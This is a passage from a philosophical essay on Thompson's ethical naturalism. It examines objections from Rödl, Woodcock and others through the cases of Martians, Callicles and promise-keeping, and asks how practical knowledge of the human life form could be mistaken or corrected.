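Thompson could also use his comparison between life forms and languages. English speakers know without doing a survey that the plural of "foot" is "feet". It is the plural only because English speakers know and use it, yet a child who says "foots" is wrong, however firmly she sticks to it. Here people's knowledge clearly helps to constitute what they know, but each of them can still be mistaken. If moral knowledge were like this, Felix's commitment to breaking promises wouldn't make him right, because the standard would depend on what human beings characteristically know.

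This answers one half of Ometto's dilemma, but only by making morality look like a custom. If English speakers had all said "foots" for centuries, they wouldn't have been making a mistake. Naturalists wanted to show that justice is more than etiquette, so they can't say the same about a society that has always cheated strangers. They have to go back to Anscombe's point that human beings need to be able to rely on one another's word, and they need this whether or not anyone knows it.

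It therefore seems best to divide Thompson's suggestion in two. By knowing what a promise requires of them, people help make promising the practice it is, and so help make it true that human beings live by promises. But this doesn't make living by promises good for them. Thompson's model of practical knowledge fits the practice but not its goodness, which people can only recognize and can get wrong.

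Ometto suspects that Thompson was wrong to assume that what we know in living a human life is the same thing an outsider could record in a natural history, but he doesn't conclude that ethical naturalism is false.

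## Is what we know from within one natural species among others?

Suppose a Martian moves in next door to Marta. He talks, makes plans and does business, but his ancestors evolved on Mars. When Marta thinks that one should keep one's promises, does "one" include him? Thompson has to say that it doesn't, for the same reason that it excludes twin humans. Rödl came to believe that this can't be right, because what Marta knows when she knows how to act is not a species.

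### Could Callicles be right about Martians?

Moral philosophers often write that "it is impermissible to do A", but Thompson complains that they rarely ask to whom such statements apply. A writer who gives verdicts on trolley problems may be working out the practices of the modern West or addressing every thinking being in the universe. Thompson's naturalist says that her most general principles apply only to human beings.

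Thompson compares practical reason with other natural powers, such as sight. Which colours an animal must tell apart to see well depends on its species, and we have no idea what good eyesight would be in a Martian. Thompson thinks we know just as little about what would count as a reason for acting among Martians. So even if Callicles was wrong to hold that justice cripples the strong among humans, he may be right about Martians. Thompson suggests that naturalists should "confess to immoralism about the Martians".

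In *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, a discussion of Foot's book, Thompson describes some possible species. Any creature that acts on its thoughts must be able to do one thing because it helps with another. In a "Humean" species, named after David Hume, practical reasoning would consist only of finding means to the ends that appetite supplies. Members of a "Hobbesian" species would also reason about their own long-term interests. Thompson isn't certain that the idea of a Hobbesian species, or of one that fits Callicles, is coherent, but he thinks Foot has to leave room for both. If Marta's neighbour is a Martian from a Humean species, he may have no defect as a member of that species even if he lets her tomatoes die after promising to water them.

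Thompson rejects two claims about every possible reasoner. Kant believed that the moral law applies to anyone who reasons about what to do. Hume's followers believe that reasoning about means is the only possible practical reasoning. Thompson finds both claims extraordinarily strong, like a claim about what good eyesight must be in every animal that sees.

Thompson argues from appearances that our own species isn't Humean. We call people's choices reasonable or unreasonable without first asking what they want, and once we see that such judgments could be true of some species, we have little reason to think that they are all false of ours. But he admits that at a certain level our confidence in justice must be groundless. He compares this confidence to Kant's "fact of reason", our awareness that the moral law binds us, which Kant thought we could not derive from anything more basic.

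### Mutants, aliens and a murderer

Woodcock (2018), in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, argues that naturalists can't say who is subject to the norms they describe. He begins with mutants. Meerkats post sentinels that call out when a predator approaches, but the first meerkats to do this were oddities, and so were the first of our ancestors to feel more sympathy than their companions. It seems wrong to call these individuals defective because of traits we count as good in their descendants.

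Foot's requirement about function deals with many of these cases, since an extra alarm call hinders nothing that the animal needs to do. Cases where a feature is lost are harder. Emus descend from birds that could fly, so Woodcock asks how naturalists should judge the mutants that put fewer resources into their wings. Naturalists can answer that small wings were a defect at first and stopped being one as the birds' way of life changed. Woodcock finds such time-relative standards counterintuitive where a mutation is plainly beneficial. He thinks naturalists do better to revise their account of how the kind lives, which their theory allows.

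Aliens raise a different problem. If a Martian resembles us in most respects, we would expect a moral theory to cover whether he should be honest. A naturalist could say that honesty binds him because he is rational, but then species would no longer matter. Woodcock says the naturalist's theory would just be Kantian ethics with a "dispensable taxonomic backstory". Alternatively, the naturalist could say that each rational species has its own norms, and that species with similar lives will probably have similar ones. Woodcock considers this a good reply, although it allows for species whose norms would horrify us.

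Woodcock's main objection is that these replies cause trouble for the naturalist when combined. Francis Dolarhyde, the murderer in Thomas Harris's novel *Red Dragon*, believes that he has become a being far above humanity and that he may kill people as lions kill hyenas. A Kantian can condemn Dolarhyde without discussing his species, because he can reason. A naturalist first has to show that he is human. The obvious evidence is his body and his genes, but Woodcock thinks naturalists can no longer use it. They answered the problem about mutants by saying that we bring the norms of a life form to our observations and that biological facts don't settle those norms, which allows Dolarhyde to bring norms of his own.

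This objection doesn't apply to Thompson, who never says people choose their life form. A man who thinks he is Napoleon still refers to himself when he says "I". In the same way, when Dolarhyde thinks about "the life form I bear", he refers to the human form, whatever he believes about himself. Woodcock expects naturalists to appeal to facts at this point, and warns that each of their replies revives another objection. But the facts that make Dolarhyde human don't have to settle what is good in a human being. Similarly, the jellyfish expert discovered by observation that her specimen wasn't a cross jelly, but she didn't think counting tentacles would by itself tell her how many a sound one has.

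The problem about aliens is harder to solve. If Thompson appeals only to the human species, he has no principle to offer a Martian living among us, and if he appeals to reason in general, he becomes a Kantian.

### Organs, animals and generations

Rödl (2024), in *Non-Natural Goodness*, asks what sort of thing could be good in a way that guides action. He starts with means, such as cutting bread thinly to make a better sandwich. The thin slice is good only if the sandwich is good, and if the sandwich is good only as a means to something else, the same question arises about that further end. As long as we think only about means to separate ends, we never reach anything good in itself.

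Rödl finds a way out of this regress in living things, where he distinguishes three processes. In the inner process, an organism maintains itself. The heart pumps blood to the lungs, and the lungs supply the heart with oxygen. The organs serve one another, so the chain of means is circular and needs no end outside the organism.

In the outer process, an animal acts as a whole on its surroundings. When a chimpanzee grasps a strawberry, its arm and hand move together, but the chimpanzee itself does the grasping, not any part of it. The chimpanzee eats the strawberry and makes it part of its body. Living uses up what it has eaten, so it soon has to look for food again. Rödl thinks Thomas Hobbes in effect took practical thought to be an animal's awareness of this process, since Hobbes gave everyone a natural right to use anything that might keep him alive. Rödl's cat Charly treats a fly this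 way when she crushes it. Rödl says that to think of other people in this way is evil itself.

In the genus process, each animal comes from others of its kind and eventually dies, while the kind continues. Rödl holds that an animal has no good apart from its kind. Some ants die defending their nest, and he denies that this is bad for them, because things are good or bad for an ant only by the standard of how ants of its kind live.

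The genus process seems to offer a way to avoid Hobbes's view. If Marta's good depends on how human beings live together, as an ant's good depends on how ants live together, then acting well may require her to give up some of her own comfort. Rödl reads Anscombe, Foot and Thompson as looking for human goodness in the genus process.

### The apple

Rödl points out that an account of a practice among leafcutter ants could have the same form as Anscombe's account of why people need promises. Anscombe explains why it is necessary *that people keep* their promises, but when Marta decides what to do, she thinks that it is necessary *to keep* hers. Anscombe saw this difference, and said that a person moves from the first thought to the second only if he has a purpose that nothing but acting well can serve. Rödl objects that she never says what this purpose is. Geach says that the purpose of human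 life is to know and love God, but Rödl replies that this doesn't help us until we understand what it means.

On Rödl's reading, Thompson removes the gap by treating Marta's thought that one must keep one's promises as already knowledge of the human life form, so she needs no further purpose to connect the two. Rödl calls this "humanity thinking humanity". He rejects the phrase's suggestion of a giant mind that thinks alongside Marta's and Jonas's, because such a mind's thoughts would be no concern of Marta's.

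Rödl's example is a sale. Marta thinks, "I sell you this apple," and Jonas thinks, "I buy this apple from you." She can't be selling it to him unless he is buying it, so in thinking of the sale she already thinks of him as thinking of it too. She doesn't first think about the apple and then form an opinion about what Jonas is thinking. Rödl takes from Fichte the idea that this is one thought shared by two people.

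Generic self-consciousness has the same structure, with everyone in place of the pair. The thinker knows, in thinking the thought, that everyone thinks it. Rödl finds an example in Kant's idea of a practical law. It is part of being such a law that people know it binds them, so when Marta thinks that one must keep one's promises, she doesn't also have to guess what other people think.

Felix's case makes this hard to accept if it means that everyone has the same thought. It is more plausible as an account of how people address one another. When Marta reproaches Felix for breaking his word, she speaks to him as someone who knows better, as Müller does. Even so, the sale is a much easier case, because there is no sale unless both Marta and Jonas take part, whereas Marta could firmly believe in a principle that everyone else rejected. The sale illustrates what a thought shared by everyone would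 be like, but it does not show that anyone has such thoughts.

### The charge of incoherence

Rödl's objection to Thompson can be set out like this:

1. Someone who is not an ant can describe what ants need, and a description of what human beings need has the same form.
2. So nothing in such a description requires the person who gives it to belong to the kind she describes.
3. Practical thought does require this. In thinking that one must keep one's promises, Marta thinks of herself as one of those who must.
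4. So practical thought is not a description of what some kind of creature needs.
5. So the humanity that Marta knows in practical thought is not one genus beside others.

Rödl believes that Thompson accepts the third step, because Thompson agrees with Kant that a practical thought is one in which the thinker knows her own kind from within. But Thompson also holds that this kind is one natural species among others, such as jellyfish and perhaps Martians. Rödl concludes that Thompson's position is incoherent.

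To explain the last step, Rödl compares humanity with being. Aristotle denied that being is a genus, since there is no other group of things alongside the things that exist. Rödl thinks humanity has the same standing in practical thought. He therefore thinks the complaint against "speciesism", the practice of favouring one's own species, is partly right, but that its proponents are wrong to treat the welfare of all nature as a goal to promote.

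Rödl accepts that human beings eat, breed and die, but he doesn't think it follows that biology explains what human life is. A cell divides by means of chemical reactions, he says, but it doesn't follow that the laws of chemistry explain what cell division is. An ant's life is one term in the succession of generations, and it can't ask why it should die for the nest, whereas Marta can ask why she should sacrifice anything "at the altar of the species", and a description of what the species needs won't answer her question.

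The first four steps are convincing, and they explain why McDowell's wolf can know what wolves need and still stay where he is. The move to the fifth step is much weaker, because it draws a conclusion about what Marta is thinking of from how she thinks of it. Only Marta can think of Marta as "I", yet she is still one person among many, and Jonas can describe her. Similarly, the man with the camera has a special way of knowing that he is taking it upstairs, but that doesn't make his taking it upstairs a special kind of event. Thompson can therefore agree that practical thought isn't a description of a species and still hold that it is knowledge of one.

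Rödl could answer that "I" contrasts with "you" and "she", while "everyone" leaves nobody out. The dispute then depends on who "everyone" is, and here the example of the Martian supports Rödl better than that of the ants. Suppose the Martian buys an apple from Marta, eats it and refuses to pay. Marta will think that he has wronged her and that he knows it. According to Thompson, her principle about paying debts covers only human beings, and the Martian's, if he has one, covers only Martians. Even if the two principles happened to match, that alone would not explain how he owes the money *to her*. If a sale is a single thought shared by buyer and seller, Marta and the Martian seem to have already shared a practical thought.

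Thompson could reply that Marta has misunderstood her neighbour. If his species is Humean, he handed over coins on other occasions only because this got him apples, and no sale in Rödl's sense ever took place. Marta would have to find out whether this is so. But if she finds that he can buy and sell in that sense, at least one of her principles seems to apply beyond her species.

### Norway rats and football

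Thompson had defended the natural reading of "human" at length before Rödl's essay appeared, in his lecture "Forms of Nature", which was published in 2013 and which Rödl cites in a 2022 reprint. As Whyman describes the lecture in *Dialectical Aristotelianism*, Thompson is arguing against McDowell. Thompson argues that if what makes us human is just the ability to reflect on our own thoughts, then we have the same nature as rational Martians, or as McDowell's wolf, and "human" doesn't pick out anything specific. He prefers to treat "human" as the same kind of term as "Norway rat" and "coastal redwood".

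Thompson knows that this can sound absurdly conservative, as if people should reason, "Men dance, so I'll dance too." To avoid this, he uses Aristotle's distinction between *sophia* and *phronesis*. *Sophia*, or theoretical wisdom, concerns things that are the same everywhere, such as what is straight or white. *Phronesis*, or practical wisdom, concerns things like the healthy and the good, which differ between human beings and fish. Thompson argues that "human" is a practical concept, which we apply from within the life it describes. When Marta thinks about what to do, she is leading a human life, not studying human beings in order to copy them. This is so even when she decides that most people do it badly.

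Whyman illustrates this with football. A spectator can learn the rules and where each player should stand, but a striker's sense of when to shoot exists only in playing. The comparison also supports Thompson against Rödl. Players know football in a way that spectators don't, but both know the same game, and it is still one game among others, such as tennis and chess.

Thompson comes closer to Rödl when he takes up Marx's early term "species-being" and calls "human" each person's "original universal", the general concept she needs in order to have any others. Whyman traces the idea to Ludwig Feuerbach, who held that only a being that can think about its own species can think about the nature of other things. If this is right, Marta needs the concept "human" before she can list any species. But she can still add humanity to the list afterwards, next to the Norway rat, and Rödl has not shown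 that she would then be writing about something else.

### Can a rational life be a natural one?

In an essay that Settegast reviews, Matthias Haase holds, like Rödl in *Self-Consciousness*, that human beings act from an understanding of their life form. He considers three models of how the goodness of such beings could still be natural without being a more complicated version of an ant's.

Haase defends a transformative model, which he finds in Aristotle, and rejects the abstractive and additive models. As their names suggest, an abstractive model would look for what plants, animals and people have in common once we leave out their differences, and an additive model would put reason on top of an unchanged animal nature. On the transformative model, there are three basic types of life: plants, which feed and grow; animals, which also perceive; and rational beings. Each higher type has the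 powers of the lower ones but changes how they work. For example, Marta gets hungry as a dog does, but she can wait for her guests before she eats or skip lunch to visit her sister, so reason enters into how she feeds herself.

Rödl's view is surprisingly close to this. He says that asking whether the human life he describes is different from our animal life is like asking whether the soul is a different thing from the body. He and Haase differ more clearly over whether rational life could come in several species. Haase, who also uses Marx's term, applies it to a whole category of life that knows itself in acting, and human beings may be only one species in that category. He suggests that conflict between the wills of those who live this type of life cannot be inevitable. Settegast sees that justice might then hold between different rational species as well as within each, which is what the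 case of the unpaid apple seemed to require. But he worries that this moves the basis of justice from the human life form to rational life in general, and so towards Kant.

A naturalist could accept part of this. Perhaps any creatures that can make agreements owe it to one another to keep them, whatever their species. But what they need to agree about would depend on how they live. For example, a species whose food never ran short might not need promises about tomatoes. The human life form would then explain much of what justice requires of Marta, but not why justice binds her at all. Thompson wanted more than this, since he holds that justice might have no place among Martians who think and act on their thoughts.

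Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*, asks what would make such a view a form of naturalism. She reduces the case for it to two premises. The first is that the norms of natural goodness are natural, and the second is that moral norms are the norms of natural goodness for human beings. The two are hard to defend together. If "naturally good" means "good for survival and reproduction", the first premise is safe, but critics cite research that would then make xenophobia, or even the killing of infants, naturally good in us, which casts doubt on the second. If naturalists answer, as Lott does, that we learn what is good in human life through practical reason, the second premise looks safer, but it is no longer obvious that the norms are part of nature.

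Moosavi thinks it doesn't help to say that we know these norms in a special way, because the critics are asking what sort of thing we know. She answers that naturalists can still call themselves naturalists if they show that moral norms are continuous with the norms we need in order to understand plants and other animals. To show this, they have to engage with biology, and she sees promise in recent work that gives organisms a larger role in explaining development and evolution.

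This test is fair but harder to pass than it may look. Research on organisms could support the first premise by showing that biologists need norms to understand a beaver or an oak. It could not show that justice is a norm of the same sort, which is the second premise and the one Rödl denies. Haase's transformative model offers a kind of continuity between such norms and justice, but the more reason transforms our animal powers, the less we can learn about what is good in Marta from studying beavers.

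### Is Thompson too close to Kant?

Rödl thinks Thompson ties practical thought too closely to nature. The philosopher Tom Angier, by contrast, accuses Thompson of a Kantian apriorism, in which life forms belong to our way of thinking and not to the world. Thompson invites the charge by calling the concept of a life form a priori. *Species natures*, a critique of Foot and Thompson, sketches a "projectivist" position on which we do presuppose life forms when we describe organisms, but read them into what we see.

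Eckert's conference paper *Character Education, Ethical Naturalism, and the Philosophy of Nature* (2026) responds to Angier. Eckert concedes that some passages in Thompson's *Life and Action* (2008) seem to treat the scheme as a set of categories that we apply to the world, but he argues that Foot and Thompson are best read as realists. Foot imagined Martians who don't think in terms of good and bad. They land in a rainforest and notice that they can describe its plants and animals in statements with a special logical form. Foot says they would be right to see this as an interesting fact about what exists.

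Eckert finds support in the philosopher of biology Denis Walsh, who rejects the view that organisms are mere vehicles for their genes. Walsh argues that organisms pursue goals and respond to the opportunities and obstacles around them. On his view, natural selection is the overall result of what they do, not a separate force that acts on them. Eckert also cites Robert Koons and Alexander Pruss, who argue that the power to reason must be able to go wrong, or there would be no difference between good and bad inferences. They deny that statistics or evolutionary history can explain what going wrong is, and conclude that a power has its own conditions of normal working. Eckert compares this to Thompson's claim that we can't describe a living thing without relying on a standard for its kind.

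These arguments make realism about life forms more attractive, but they don't establish it. Organisms could pursue goals even if there were no single way of living that belongs to each species. The argument about reasoning, if it works, shows that a thinker's power of inference has a standard. But this standard might be the same for every thinker on any planet, which would fit Kant's view better than Thompson's.

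In making this charge, Angier also conflates two claims that Thompson distinguishes. Thompson treats certain concepts as a priori, but he doesn't hold that we can work out a priori what is good for every rational being, which is the claim he criticizes in Kant.

However, realism makes Rödl's question more pressing. If Foot's Martians can discover life forms in a rainforest, they can also discover the human one in a town. They could record that human beings keep their promises without feeling any obligation to keep promises themselves. Thompson has to hold that Marta knows this same fact when she picks up the watering can.

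## How could such knowledge be mistaken, and what would correct it?

The jellyfish expert took her first umbrella jelly for a deformed cross jelly and discovered her mistake by looking at more jellies. Marta thinks that human beings keep their promises and that something is wrong with Felix because he doesn't. If her belief doesn't rest on observing people, it is hard to see how she could discover that it was mistaken.

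Thompson admits the difficulty near the end of *Apprehending Human Form*. He says we can judge which practical thoughts and kinds of upbringing are sound in a human being only by using our own basic judgments about what makes sense and what counts as a reason. Each of us must also recognize that these judgments come from our own upbringing and reflection. On his account, anyone who calls a principle good implicitly claims that human beings characteristically think this way. The claim is true if the person's understanding has developed well, which Thompson considers improbable.

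### Callicles and the lion cubs

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles tells Socrates that the weak majority invented justice to protect themselves from stronger people. The majority take the best of the young and tame them like lion cubs, with spells and charms, telling them that nobody should have more than an equal share. Callicles says that a man with a strong enough nature will one day shake all this off and become master of those who tamed him.

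Thompson sees Callicles as a naturalist like Foot, though an immoral one, who disagrees with her about which upbringings damage people. He imagines a father worrying that, if Callicles is right, teaching his daughter to be just is binding her feet, "spiritually speaking", or turning her into a bonsai. Bonsai growers win prizes for trees that are stunted as trees, so the father's pride in a well-behaved child wouldn't show that he had brought her up well.

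Callicles argues from the fact that, among animals and among cities at war, the stronger take what they want from the weaker. By Thompson's standards this is a poor argument, because the habits of lions are evidence only about lions, and what cities often do need not be characteristic of human life. But Callicles could drop the evidence and say that he simply sees that it makes sense for the strong to take more. If Marta says that she sees the opposite, he can reply that she does so only because somebody tamed her.

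Callicles and Marta can't both be right. A Martian who thought as Callicles does might just be different from Marta, but Callicles is human, so he and Marta are thinking about the same life form. They contradict each other, like two people in one room who say "it's cold here" and "it's warm here". The contradiction doesn't show which of them is wrong.

### What Socrates tries

Socrates tries to change Callicles's mind by appealing to other things Callicles believes. Callicles holds that the best life is one of large desires and the means to satisfy them, and he agrees that pleasure and the good are the same. Socrates then asks him about battle, where cowards are at least as pleased as brave men when the enemy retreats. If pleasure is the good, the cowards are doing at least as well as the brave, but Callicles despises cowards. He ends up saying that of course some pleasures are better than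 others.

Socrates found two of Callicles's judgments that couldn't both be true, and Callicles gave up the one he cared about less. Neither of them had to survey human beings to do this. So we can correct some of our practical judgments by means of others, even though all of them come from upbringing and reflection. But a more careful Callicles could make his view consistent by giving up his claim about pleasure, while continuing to admire brave and powerful men and despise justice. Marta would still think his view false.

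She might do better to ask what he means by saying that an upbringing in justice cripples people. A lame man can't walk, and a tree in a small pot can't grow to its full height. If justice cripples, there should be something that just people can't do. If Callicles says that they can't be brave, or can't form and carry out ambitious plans, we can test this by looking for counterexamples. But if he says that they can't bring themselves to rule others for their own advantage, Marta will agree but deny that this is a loss, and they will be back to their judgments about what is worth doing.

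### What could count as evidence?

Many critics would like naturalists to pay more attention to how people actually behave. Woodcock reports two of their complaints. Elijah Millgram's "Pollyanna Problem" is that naturalists have too cheerful a picture of human nature and ignore its unattractive side. Alasdair MacIntyre has pointed out that promise-breakers could remain part of the human population for generations. Naturalists usually reply that a natural-historical judgment doesn't report what is typical. Jessy Jordan, answering an earlier argument of Woodcock's, accepts that Foot's standard isn't grounded in what is empirically typical, but denies that this is a fatal weakness.

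Woodcock thinks this kind of reply risks making naturalism so indeterminate that it has no content. The objection is serious, because if no finding about people could count against "the human being keeps her promises", then presumably none could count against Callicles's claim that "the strong human being takes what he can". Marta and Callicles could then both accept the theory that we should live as human beings characteristically live, and each fill in the details with whatever they already believed.

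A related problem arises even for jellyfish and bobcats. In *Species natures*, Lewens argues that the facts about a species underdetermine its life form, so it is unclear what makes one natural-historical judgment true and a competing one false. Lockhart and Lott (2024), in *Are life forms real?*, reply that naturalists can meet this challenge however we interpret it. But they add that Thompson's argument for life forms is no evidence for any particular claim about a species. It shows that we must think of an armadillo as having some life form, but we have to observe armadillos to learn that the armadillo has four legs. Similarly, Marta and Callicles both use Thompson's schemas correctly, so the schemas can't settle their dispute.

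Land (2019), in *Function and Goodness in the Work of Philippa Foot*, explains why observation may not settle it either. He borrows an example of a deer that escapes predators by camouflage, although deer characteristically escape by running. The camouflage keeps this deer alive, but on Foot's account it isn't naturally good, because it helps only by accident. To tell functions from accidents, we have to know what a kind of animal needs to achieve and how it characteristically achieves it. With deer, we at least know that they need to survive and reproduce, but Foot denies that human ends stop there.

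Suppose we found that most people distrust strangers and that this often helps them. Distrust might belong to a sound human life, as running belongs to a deer's, or it might be a widespread habit that happens to be useful. To decide, we would need to know what a good human life is, which is what we hoped to learn from the evidence. Land concludes that we are unlikely to know the human kind in Foot's sense, at least if that knowledge has to be empirically informed.

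This is a good argument against deriving a moral standard from a description of human behaviour. But evidence can count against a belief that doesn't rest on evidence. If I add up a restaurant bill in my head, my answer doesn't rest on a calculator's result, but I should check my sum if a calculator gives a different total. Similarly, the man with the camera should think again if he finds no stairs.

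Moral beliefs can be open to evidence in the same way. Suppose Marta's grandmother was sure that parents should beat their children because children don't grow up honest otherwise. If she had learned that beaten children lie more, she would have had to reconsider. Marta's belief about promises also depends on facts, though not on how many people keep them. She would have good reason to doubt it if human beings got on perfectly well without being able to rely on one another's word. Woodcock quotes several naturalists who welcome this kind of check. Richard Kim, for instance, thinks naturalists need observation to protect them from wishful thinking.

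Facts about what people need rule out some accounts of a good human life, so naturalism isn't empty. But they probably don't rule out every account except Marta's.

### Can we interpret ourselves wrongly?

Another reply to the charge of ignoring science is that claims about the human form are a kind of self-interpretation. In *Philippa Foot's Metaethics*, Hacker-Wright says Foot holds that ethical judgment inevitably reflects how we understand ourselves as a sort of rational animal, including what we think makes such an animal good or bad. For example, when Callicles calls justice a form of taming, he already relies on an idea of what he would be like untamed. Woodcock notes that naturalists of this type readily admit that they bring values to the interpretation.

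If this is right, it is unfair to ask Marta to prove her view from value-free facts, since Callicles can't prove his that way either. But it also makes her view look suspiciously safe from correction. She uses her practical judgments to decide what human life is like, and then finds that human life, so understood, supports those judgments, which is like checking a tape measure against itself. *Ethical Naturalism and the Justification of Claims about Human Form*, an article in *Dialogue*, examines whether such claims can be self-validating.

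Ordinary interpretations can be mistaken, and the assumptions behind them need not keep us from finding this out. A reader may trust the narrator of a novel for nine chapters and realize in the tenth that he has been lying. She can't make sense of that chapter without giving up one of the assumptions she brought to the book. People can misread themselves too. A man who prides himself on needing nobody may fall ill, find that he longs for visitors, and realize that he was wrong about what he cares about. He didn't learn this by studying the species, and he may come to think that he was wrong about other people as well.

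He could also say that the illness had weakened him and that his longing didn't count. Callicles might say the same. If someone explains away every experience that doesn't fit, he makes his interpretation impossible to refute, and the indeterminacy objection then holds against him. So our claims about human life aren't justified just because they are self-interpretations. They have some support when they make sense of our lives and could have failed to do so.

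Hacker-Wright also describes a naturalism influenced by Aquinas, on which moral virtue perfects our powers of desire. This gives Marta something more definite to dispute with Callicles. Socrates compares a man whose desires keep growing to someone who has to keep filling leaky jars. Callicles answers that a man whose jars are full lives like a stone. They disagree about what a desire in good condition is like, and each can draw on a lifetime of having desires.

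### But somebody taught her

Marta learned from her parents to keep promises. She heard what they said and saw what they did, so her moral knowledge may seem to come from observation after all, just less systematic observation than the jellyfish expert's. Thompson accepts that people come to grasp practical truths through upbringing and local customs. He calls explaining how this happens a "very difficult problem" and leaves it for another essay.

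The objection confuses how someone acquired a piece of knowledge with what now justifies it. Suppose a teacher uses beads to show a child that seven and five make twelve, and tells her that the capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar. Years later she discovers that he made up half his lessons. She would be sensible to look up the capital, but she has no need to check the sum again, because only her belief about the capital still depends on his word.

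Marta's knowledge about promises is more like knowing the sum. If she found out that her father had broken most of his promises, she would be angry with him but wouldn't conclude that promises don't matter. Still, she can't prove that promises bind her in the way she can prove that seven and five make twelve. And a pupil of Callicles might hold on to what he had learned just as firmly after losing respect for his teacher. So the distinction shows that learned knowledge needn't rest on observation, but it doesn't show that what someone has learned is true.

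In *Learning from another*, Moll and Kern (2020) claim more boldly that learning is "not an empirical concept" when we apply it to human beings. They start from psychologists and philosophers who explain human learning as animal learning plus a special ability, such as grasping concepts, relating to other people or reflecting on what one knows. Moll and Kern ask where this ability comes from. It can't come from human learning, which it is supposed to explain. If it is innate, or if we acquire it as other animals acquire skills, they don't see how it could change the way we learn rather than just widen the range of things we can do.

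Moll and Kern prefer to begin with the human life form, which they call self-conscious because its members explain what they do by reference to the kind of being they are. Someone who says that she believes the tomatoes are red "because I saw them" represents herself as a being that can find things out by looking. Babies can't give such explanations. Moll and Kern argue that they can become able to only by learning, and that this follows from the idea of a self-conscious life. In *Life and Mind* (2019), Kern had found a similar thought in Hegel, who holds that the concept of upbringing isn't empirical even though upbringing is an empirical process.

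Moll and Kern say that human learning has three features, which we can understand only together:

- It is general. A child learns how something is done, and not just what one person did. In an experiment of Moll's, four-year-olds had to get an object out of a narrow tube by pouring in water to make it float. Most of them failed even after an adult told them about someone who had solved a similar problem with water. When the adult said "Water can be used as a tool", most succeeded.
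- It is second-personal. When a mother steps on the pedals of a bicycle and says "Now you do this", the child takes her to be the same kind of being as himself, only further along. The mother thinks of him in the corresponding way.
- It is reflective. The child knows that riding a bicycle is more than anything his mother does on this occasion, so he can see that his own attempts fall short of it.

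The experiment shows that young children can use general statements to solve problems, but it can't show that learning is part of the concept of a self-conscious life. Someone might imagine creatures that could give reasons soon after birth, just as foals can walk. Moll and Kern argue that such creatures would have to regard their own life form as something other than themselves, but few readers will find this claim obvious.

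Even without the bolder claim, their account helps to explain how people can improve on their upbringing. If Marta learned from her father how to keep promises, and not merely how he behaves, she can tell when he breaks one and hold him to the standard she learned from him. But Moll and Kern describe the teacher as someone whose actions fully match what she teaches, while the learner's fall short. This is reasonable for cycling. In ethics, however, the teacher may be Callicles. A boy who learns from him to take whatever he can get will also notice where he falls short of his teacher, and will get better at it. People can pass on mistakes in the same second-personal, general and reflective way as knowledge.

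### Not knowing, being wrong and not acting

Thompson allows for two failures, lacking the knowledge and having it without acting on it. Callicles fits neither, because he has thought about justice and acts on what he thinks. If he is wrong, he has a false belief where Marta has knowledge.

Small children are normally ignorant of practices such as promising. *Life and Mind* quotes Aristotle's distinction between a person who could learn grammar because she is human, one who has learned it but isn't thinking about it, and one who is using it now. A two-year-old is like the first person, because she can learn what a promise is but hasn't yet. Her ignorance isn't a defect at her age, though it would be at thirty, and teaching corrects it.

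Some ignorance may be harder to cure because everybody shares it. Schwartz (2017) argues that human beings can't construct a reasonably comprehensive account of human nature, and that Foot's theory therefore can't provide a useful framework for moral disputes. The argument is less convincing about promises than about morality as a whole. Marta can know that she should water the tomatoes without a full account of human life, just as people spoke correctly for thousands of years before anyone wrote a grammar. But she might need such an account when she faces a question that nobody has faced before.

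False belief needs a different remedy. Callicles already knows what promises are and what people expect of those who make them, so explaining this to him again would not help. He has to give up something he is sure of, and being sure but wrong feels much like knowing. He may come to see that his belief conflicts with others he holds, or that it depends on a mistake about what people need. He may also find that he can't make sense of his own life in the terms he has been using. None of these considerations is certain to persuade him, and Marta has to allow that they could also count against her.

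Suppose, finally, that Marta comes home tired, knows that she should water the tomatoes, and stays on the sofa. She is like the person in Aristotle's example who has learned grammar but isn't using it. She needs to get up, but she doesn't need to correct any of her beliefs.

It can be hard to tell these failures apart. If Felix hides his broken promises, makes excuses for them and is ashamed when somebody finds out, he probably knows better but doesn't act on it. If he calmly explains that promises are for other people, he has a false belief, like Callicles. He may also have moved from the first condition to the second, since a man who keeps failing to do what he knows he should has a motive for changing his mind about it.

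## What can an observer who is not human know of human life?

Thompson imagines pointing a telescope at Mars. If he watched for long enough, he might discover that Martians think and act on their thoughts, and he would know this in the way the jellyfish expert knows about tentacles. He can work out the same about human beings from his own case, without a telescope. A Martian investigator would have to study us, and Thompson says that this investigator would know the very same facts about human beings, only "from sideways on". He concludes, as he did about the man with the camera and the onlooker, that there are "two forms of knowledge, but not two things known".

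He has in mind thin facts, such as that human beings get hungry. A Martian could plausibly establish these. But suppose the Martian writes in its notes on human life, "Humans keep their promises." Marta thinks that one should keep one's promises. Does the Martian know what Marta knows?

### What could be wrong with an observer's knowledge?

Someone who feels that the Martian must be missing something may have any of four complaints about his knowledge. It may be derivative, meaning that he has it only because human beings already know something. It may be incomplete, leaving out facts that people know. It may be less reliable than theirs, or unable to guide action as theirs does.

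Marta has had a heart all her life but knows very little about it. Her cardiologist learned from a ten-minute scan that one of its valves leaks. Thompson counts a doctor's knowledge as purely empirical, the same in form as an expert's knowledge of jellyfish. It therefore doesn't matter here that the cardiologist has a heart too, and a Martian with the same scanner could have found the leak.

The cardiologist also knows that Marta gets a pain in her chest on the stairs. She knows this only because Marta told her, so her knowledge is derivative. But Marta told her everything she knew about when the pain comes, so the cardiologist's knowledge of that is as complete as Marta's. It may also be more reliable, because the cardiologist took notes. When Marta insists six months later that the pain began in spring, the cardiologist can look up the date and tell her it was January.

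Incomplete knowledge need not be derivative or unreliable. A doctor who had only an electrical trace of Marta's heartbeat would not know how she felt, but he would not rely on her account of herself, and he would judge her pulse better than she could. A tired junior doctor using a faulty stethoscope to tell whether her heart was racing would be looking for the same fact that she knows by feeling it pound. He would not rely on her to find it, but he would get it wrong more often than she does.

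People are usually the best judges of what they themselves are doing, but there are exceptions. Dorothea Debus (2010), in a critical review of Rödl's *Self-Consciousness*, imagines a patient who opens a door and explains that her dead father, who sometimes thinks thoughts in her head, thought that it should be opened. Anyone watching can tell that the action was hers, even though she may attribute it to her father.

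The complaint about guiding action needs more care, because observers often act on what they know. The cardiologist operates because of what she saw on the scan, and the investigator would find his entry about promises very useful if he wanted to lend money on Earth. But the entry doesn't commit him to keeping a promise of his own. He could know all about human promising, at first hand and without error, and still not have settled what to do, whereas Marta is settling what to do when she thinks that she should keep her word to Jonas.

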